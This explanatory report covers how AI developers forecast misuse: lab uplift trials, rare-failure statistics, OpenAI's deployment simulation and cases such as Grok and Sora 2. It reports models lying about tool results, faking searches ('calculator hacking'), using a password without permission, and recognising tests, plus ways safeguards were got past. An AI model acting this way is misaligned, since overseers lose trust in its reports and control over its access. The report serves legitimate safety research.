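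The trial is strong evidence against the forecast that about a quarter of beginners with models would succeed, since 27% would have meant about 21 people instead of four. It does not refute the forecast that models would double a beginner's chances. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Given how few people succeeded with the internet alone, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

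Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate and final steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded. In cell culture, the task at which beginners did best, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. More likely than not, the models helped somewhat, but seldom enough for a beginner to finish.

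Forecasters expected a model to pass the virology test later than one did, and they overestimated how much models would help a beginner in a laboratory. These are different quantities, so a developer cannot correct both errors by raising or lowering all its estimates of risk. It would need to know which quantity a forecast was about and how well people had predicted that quantity before.

### Why good answers did not produce better laboratory work

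One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing or watching. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another explanation is that beginners did not use the models well. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph. But neither heavier use nor more uploaded pictures predicted success in cell culture, so more practice with AI might not have helped much.

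Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, points to the models' own mistakes. The researchers reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a step in one task where participants had to choose the right materials, which required analysis but no manual skill. In the original data, 56 people with models had requested the correct materials and only 12 went on to finish the task, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

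However, many of the 56 had requested several options at once, including the correct ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues concede that the people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. But they also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to poorly worded questions.

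This weakens the trial as evidence about current models. If a lack of practical skill had been the whole problem, better advice would have changed little. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. It warns against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse.

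Parry and colleagues had asked their panel what a repeat of the trial would find. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with language models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts predate the evidence about the models' mistakes. The forecasters had also just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high, so they may well have overcorrected.

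### Trials on screens and on paper

Zhang and colleagues used many of the same mid-2025 models, but their participants worked entirely on computers, and the results look quite different. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of problems, access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models.

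On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. In the same year, models helped beginners outscore experts on questions about laboratory work but made little measurable difference to whether beginners could finish that work. The written test results come from only ten people, none with a science background, who each alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 participants worked on programming and design problems, usually one each.

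The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the models too little. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards.

In one of the eight sets, people with models did slightly worse than people without them (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they think this removed most of the models' advantage. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the comparison less reliable. Still, the explanation fits the idea of marginal risk, because a model adds less when people can already find the answer without it.

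Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, to test an unreleased Amazon model. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used a search engine and another used the model. A third group used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tools the writers had used.

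Before the trial, the researchers decided to call uplift "material" only if the model improved some aspect of the plans by a statistically significant amount that was also at least a tenth of the grading scale. The improvement had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the uplift on radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and a second round of testing showed no material uplift.

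Yet when specialists judged the model's instructions, they found expert-level material in all four fields, from 19% of the biological plans to 69% of the chemical ones. A developer relying on expert probing alone would have seen four alarming results, but including a comparison group reduced these to one. The standard may also be too strict, because it would exclude a model that greatly helps people starting from nothing but adds little to a finished plan.

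Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' estimates of what would have happened. Such estimates can be far off. In the Active Site trial, the virologists expected 40% of beginners with models to complete real laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did.

### From uplift to risk

A release decision depends on how much harm to expect, but even a perfect trial would give only a success rate. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows one way to estimate harm from a success rate, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It supposes that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15%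 to 1.0%.

GovAI puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Since the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, the implied toll of an average epidemic is

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

The expected value of 12,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In most years nobody would die, but once in a long while the number of deaths would be enormous.

Converting trial results into estimates of risk is at least as uncertain as the trials. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that a repeat of the Active Site trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The median forecast for a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a gain of 20 percentage points roughly doubled the estimated risk. In GovAI's calculation, a gain of ten points, along with help in planning, increased the risk almost sevenfold. The two estimates concern different people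 and events, and the panel's outbreaks included laboratory accidents, which are not misuse. But the gap shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about who would attempt an attack, which a laboratory trial cannot test.

### Would offenders use the tool?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers have largely ignored how much a capability would help someone do harm in computer security. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, then estimates its frequency and consequences. Testing whether a model can complete a hacking exercise identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because offenders are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest of the assessment depends on whether the tool saves offenders money, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill and gets past existing defences.

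Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been limiting it.

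Researchers may even have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make some messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a study that scores a model on how convincing its emails are would not measure what those scammers want.

Adoption takes time, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. Their phishing figures stop in 2024, when many offenders may still have been learning to use the tools. Attack counts also may not reflect a change in quality. If the same number of emails tricked twice as many people, the harm would double but the count would stay the same.

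Benchmark scores still shouldn't be treated as measures of risk, but these replies do limit how long a developer can wait for evidence of adoption, especially where the first case of misuse could be a disaster. Safeguards also take time to build. METR estimates that recent classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

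## Estimating how often failures will occur at full scale

Uplift trials measure how much a harmful answer would help someone. A developer also needs to know how often its model will give such answers once millions of people are using it. A failure here is an output the safeguards should have prevented, such as a fake nude from the photo editor. A developer may see no failures in a few thousand tests and still face many after release, because users send far more queries than it tested.

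### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test queries and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The developer can reject any rate that would have made a clean result very unlikely, which by convention means less than 5% likely. The highest rate it cannot reject is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

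*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, for example, the rate could still be about 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million queries. To rule out a rate above one in ten million, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of queries it was worried about.

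*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each. It would average one harmful output a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Ruling out a failure rate that low would take three million tests without a failure.

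The 0.1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The rule works only if the test queries are a random sample of what users will send. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts are not representative of average traffic.

### Measuring how close a query comes to failing

A developer can learn more from each test query by sending it many times. Language models and image generators produce their outputs partly at random, so the same request can be refused nine times and then lead to a harmful result. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single output shows a specified harmful behaviour. If a tester submits the same request to the photo editor 1,000 times and gets two fake nudes, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.002.

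If tried only once, this request would almost certainly have looked safe, as would a request with an elicitation probability of one in a billion. But this request becomes a practical problem as soon as a few hundred people send something like it, while the one-in-a-billion request probably never does.

Angell and colleagues tested how many failures a single try can miss. They asked five fairly small open-weight models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 plainly harmful questions, using no tricks to get past the safeguards. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each question, then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

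| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on one try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each question were harmful. Even if it wrongly flagged only one refusal in 10,000, almost two-thirds of the questions would falsely appear to have at least one harmful answer. But it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate was probably much lower than that.

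### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones after release. The highest value in a test of 1,000 queries is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The developer can measure *Q*(100) and *Q*(1,000), and wants to know *Q*(100,000) or *Q*(10,000,000).

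It would be a mistake to extend the trend in the probabilities themselves. If *Q*(*n*) rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 as *n* went from 100 to 1,000, and kept rising tenfold at each step, it would reach 10 at ten million queries, and no probability can exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability *p* into a score:

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises whenever *p* rises, but it has no upper limit.

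The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. The maxima of many different distributions tend towards the same shape, the Gumbel distribution, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name. Where this holds, the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially at the top of the scale, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

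ln(share of queries scoring above *s*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The developer estimates *a* and *b* by fitting a line through the ten highest scores in the test.

By definition, the share of queries above the one-in-*n* level is 1/*n*, and ln(1/*n*) is −ln *n*. If *s*ₙ is the score at that level, then

−ln *n* = *a* × *s*ₙ + *b*

*s*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

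(The paper prints −*b* in this last formula, which does not follow from the line before it.) Turning the score back into a probability gives

−ln *Q*(*n*) = e^(−*s*ₙ) = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

Because *a* is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as *n* grows, and each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(1/*a*). To forecast by hand, we only need to find this factor and apply it once for each tenfold increase in *n*.

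In a hypothetical example, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.0001, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 0.001. −ln *p* falls from 9.21 for the first query to 6.91 for the second, a ratio of 0.75.

| Level | −ln *p* | *p* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query in 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | Forecast |
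| One in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| One in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 | Forecast |

The worst query in this developer's test succeeded once in 1,000 tries. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 50 tries.

Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 value had been 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been about 0.006, less than a third as high. Fitting a line through ten scores reduces this problem but does not remove it.

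Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each of *n* queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one query elicits a failure can be high even if no single query is likely to. If a thousand queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the Gumbel-tail forecasts were

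Nobody has proved that elicitation probabilities must follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the training of language models, in which errors fall in a regular way as developers use more computing power. The forecasts' performance is stronger evidence.

Researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and repeated this for four Anthropic models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

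The average error was a factor of about 50. Since nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Many of these errors would make little practical difference, because the probabilities were tiny. If the forecast is one in a trillion and the truth is one in a billion, the forecast is a thousand times too low, but the developer would make the same decision either way.

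A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. That difference may matter more than the average error, because a developer that underestimates the danger may release a model it should have held back.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other sentence that would give the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted three-quarters of the time whether the worst of the remaining queries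 would succeed more than half the time. Those forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries.

The experiments tested forecasts only for populations up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they report that it tended to overestimate, and that the overestimates grew with the size of the extrapolation.

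The more important limitation is that the attackers did not adapt. One program generated all the queries for a topic in advance, and the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same batch. The forecasts therefore apply to a larger number of similar queries, not to people who change their approach after a refusal.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. They altered a copy of the model to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled answers from it. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

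For example, suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. In 500 samples there will be about 250 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate for the original model is

250 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In practice the weights vary from one answer to the next, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few large weights dominate it. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a copy that was unsafe enough to produce harmful answers but otherwise close to the original.

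The estimated failure rate can change greatly when people phrase the same request differently. In one test, a language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one question about spreading prejudice, the estimated failure rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A developer that tests only one phrasing of each request can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude, even about users who are not trying to outwit the model.

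The smallest estimates are hard to check, and nobody has directly confirmed the estimate of one in eight million. The researchers compared their results with 10,000 ordinary samples for each question, but by the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers are compatible with any probability up to about 0.0003.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was much easier than forecasting failures after a product launch, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and, since the split was random, most questions would have had rewordings in both.

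The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a developer can apply it to its own model but an outside evaluator usually cannot. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to find rare outputs and tests it on a very small model that writes children's stories. A search for stories with extreme readability scores found highly repetitive text that no person would write, although the model gave it a high probability. Rare failures may therefore look unlike anything in the training data, so a tester who imagines only plausible human sentences could overlook them.

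### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these estimates depend on test queries that someone has to write. The developer of a popular product has another source, the conversations that users had with its previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how a team at OpenAI uses them. The procedure, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

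1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader in each category of misbehaviour, and count the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
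5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were types of content that OpenAI prohibits, including harassment, extremist propaganda and help with crimes. The other nine were about the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results, and are not misuse.

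Models seldom recognise simulations based on real conversations as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, labelled nearly all the traditional tests correctly. It took 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones for tests. The simulated replies are therefore less likely to come from a model that is behaving better because it thinks it is being tested.

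The sample size limits which failures a simulation can find. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

Noticing a new kind of behaviour takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release, they assumed that their automated search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which increases the chance of missing one. On these assumptions, they could rule out new kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would have given a limit about seven times lower, but that limit would hold only if the search could detect a new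 behaviour from a single case. At 0.003%, a behaviour could still occur about 300 times in ten million replies.

### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI already had a set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether each kind of prohibited content would become more or less common. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

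Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed on any of the prompts on that topic, so the scores stayed at zero while the failure rate in real use rose, fell and rose again.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

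| Category | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using a browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's forecasts for help with wrongdoing, the category closest to misuse, were very accurate. So was its forecast that the model would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor. For harassment, assuming no change would have been more accurate than OpenAI's forecast.

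Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better overall than that assumption. It was closer to the real rate in 11 categories and further away in 9, and its average score was slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of these. Developers most want to know about the categories with large changes, but they cannot tell before release which ones those will be.

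Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for what they call "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They had also predicted that the rate would be lower than the previous model's, but it was more than three times as high.

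The timing of the forecasts makes the test a little less strict than it could have been. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the procedure and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected errors in the figures for both comparisons.

The simulation did better at discovering a new problem. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI had a category for it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated search found it. The result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

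OpenAI has since used the procedure for other releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* of April 2026 forecasts that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any filters outside the model are applied. In the same document, OpenAI calls the procedure "still experimental" and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI has also simulated coding agents, which is more difficult because they run commands and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, so OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools' responses. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with the new model and 73 times with the previous one. The models took these actions, such as using a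 password without permission, on their own, and OpenAI's employees are unlikely to resemble people who intend harm. OpenAI says the result does not directly measure safety in public use.

That simulation was also less convincing to the model. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that the model might be in a test, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. The comparison is imprecise because several different models produced the original conversations.

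### Old conversations and new capabilities

Deployment simulation can be inaccurate because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different messages than they sent the old one. Williams and colleagues measured these effects separately for GPT-5.4 after its release. To measure the effect of the messages, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages sent to GPT-5.2 and messages sent to GPT-5.4 in the same simulated setting, then compared the two sets of replies. To measure the effect of the setting, they compared the simulated replies to GPT-5.4's own messages with its replies in real use.

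The setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

Much older messages were still useful too. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations. What people type to a chatbot seems to change slowly enough for old messages to remain a reasonable guide.

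But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, and even the WildChat users were typing to a chatbot. People could already ask any of these models for abuse, propaganda or help with a crime. Old conversations, like other records of proxy models, are poor evidence about a capability that none of those models had. Few, if any, would contain a request to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude, so replaying them with the new model would produce almost no fake nudes, even if the model would make them on request.

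The expected number of fakes is

number of edits × share that are attempts × share of attempts that succeed

If users make ten million edits a day, one edit in 100,000 is an attempt to make a fake, and 1% of attempts succeed, there would be one fake a day. If the new feature made attempts 50 times as common, there would be 50 a day, even with no change in the model's behaviour. A simulation with suitable messages can estimate the success rate, but not how many people will start making attempts, because it uses past messages.

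Williams and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model lets people do. OpenAI likewise calls users' adaptation to new capabilities a major concern, and says the simulation complements red teaming rather than replacing it.

The sample also has gaps that matter for estimating misuse. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, and access through the programming interface that other companies build on. Someone planning a fraud may well prefer a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, so the sample may contain too few offenders. The team also left out conversations with attached files, which presumably excludes every photo uploaded for editing.

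The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, continuing the conversation for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may hold for ordinary users but not for an extortionist who keeps rewording a request, because the old conversation shows only how the extortionist responded to the old model's refusals.

A small trial release would give the developer real requests for the new capability, which it could replay on later versions of the model. Jones and colleagues suggest such trials as a source of test queries, but note that the trials cannot show how use will change over time. The trial would also have to be large. If 30,000 trial edits included no attempts at a fake nude, the true share could still be as high as one in 10,000, or 1,000 attempts a day at ten million edits a day. That limit would hold only if later users behaved like the people in the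 trial.

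## How past forecasts compare with what users did

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 were unusual because they were rates, which the company could later check against measured rates. Most misuse forecasts only list harms and the safeguards meant to prevent them. We can still compare such a list with what people did after release. When the two differ, it helps to know why, because each kind of mismatch has a different remedy.

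| Outcome | Case | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not foresee the misuse | Racist role-play with GPT-3 | More varied sources for the list |
| The developer foresaw it but misjudged how often it would happen | Spam for dubious medical products with GPT-3 | Earlier data from real use |
| People foresaw it, but the developer did not act | Undressing real people with Grok | A decision to delay or restrict the feature |
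| People foresaw it, but it did not appear at the expected scale | Social breakdown caused by deepfakes | A more modest estimate |

Real cases do not always fit into one row. A developer that listed "misleading images" can claim to have foreseen almost any forged image, while one that listed 30 specific forgeries will look worse if users invent another. The result also depends on whose forecast is scored, because a company's safety staff or an outside group may have predicted a misuse that the company's official risk assessment leaves out.

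### GPT-3 and the wrong kind of propaganda

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Its researchers had focused particularly on influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion by deception, and had worked with outside experts to show how a language model could help with them. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

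OpenAI's two examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It did not specify which of them it had failed to anticipate. Its 2019 list for GPT-2 already included automated spam, so it seems to have misjudged how common the medical spam would be. The closest entry to the role-play was automated abusive posts on social media. Acting out a fantasy with the model is a different activity, so OpenAI probably had not anticipated it.

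These errors had practical consequences because OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems around the forecast. Both initially targeted risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. OpenAI admits it was slower to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy for handling it.

In past influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand. The forecasters assumed that propagandists with a language model would work in much the same way, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. It later ran a pilot study of long texts and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. By 2022 it thought that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw more people to it, could be the greater risk.

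The pilot is weak evidence about propagandists, because OpenAI describes its work on long texts as involving a small number of customers, and a covert campaign would probably not have volunteered. It is better evidence that the cap did little to prevent the violations OpenAI was seeing.

Outsiders cannot check how badly OpenAI misjudged the frequencies, because it gave no count for any type of misuse. The "hundreds" also include only the actors OpenAI caught with systems it had originally built to look for other things.

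### Sora 2 and the dead

Five years later, OpenAI published a much more detailed risk assessment for Sora 2, a model that generates realistic video with sound. OpenAI released the model on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) named the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as new risks. At launch, OpenAI limited access by invitation, restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, and blocked all video uploads. The card also states that the app would not generate public figures from a text description, and that other real people could appear only if they had opted in through a feature called "cameo".

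OpenAI then tested its filters with thousands of prompts that red teamers had designed to produce forbidden videos. The share of unsafe results that the filters blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm, and was 98.4% for sexual content that used someone's likeness. In every category, the filters let through at least 94.6% of harmless videos.

In the app's first week, NPR found the safeguards somewhat loose. The app refused many of NPR's prompts, but it easily produced a televised address in which President Richard Nixon appeared to tell Americans that the moon landing was fake. It also made a video of a drone attack on a power plant. Some videos touched on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's rules prohibit, but errors made them useless as instructions.

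Users were soon making videos of other dead public figures. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that on 16 October OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company was pausing the use of King's likeness. The app had passed a million downloads in its first five days. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes lifelike videos of King making crude remarks and mentions complaints from the families of other dead celebrities. Fortune (2025) reports that King's daughter, Bernice A. King, had called the use of his image "demeaning".

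The system card doesn't mention the dead. Read literally, its ban on public figures would have covered Nixon and King. In practice, OpenAI allowed users to depict dead celebrities, according to the law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Its main protection for everyone else was consent, and a dead person cannot opt in or complain.

The filter tests measured how well the filters enforced OpenAI's policies, so they could not have revealed this gap. Passing a video that the policies allowed was not an error. The app could have blocked every forbidden video in the test and still filled up with crude videos of King.

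It is hard to say which outcome this was. OpenAI's list included misuse of likeness, so the company foresaw the problem if that category is read broadly, but overlooked a whole class of people if it is read narrowly. It may also have considered historical figures and decided to allow them. Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 under fire over disrespectful MLK content* reports that OpenAI presented the pause as a balance between free speech and the wishes of public figures and their families. Much satire does depend on showing dead people. OpenAI had deliberately allowed users to copy cartoon characters and brands. It told NPR that it knew about the copying and thought allowing it gave people more freedom.

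### Grok and the ignored warnings

There is much more evidence of advance warning in the case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can mention Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025, xAI let users request image edits in the same way. Users could ask Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, and it would post the result publicly, where she could see it.

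People had been warning about this for months. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that produced nudity. At the time, users could not apply the setting to real photographs they uploaded. Ten days after the release, 15 organisations told US regulators and prosecutors in a letter that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”*, 2025).

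*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety teams at X also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post about such requests had more than 27 million views. For most of the year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at its rivals. Some of these accounts come from anonymous former employees, and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

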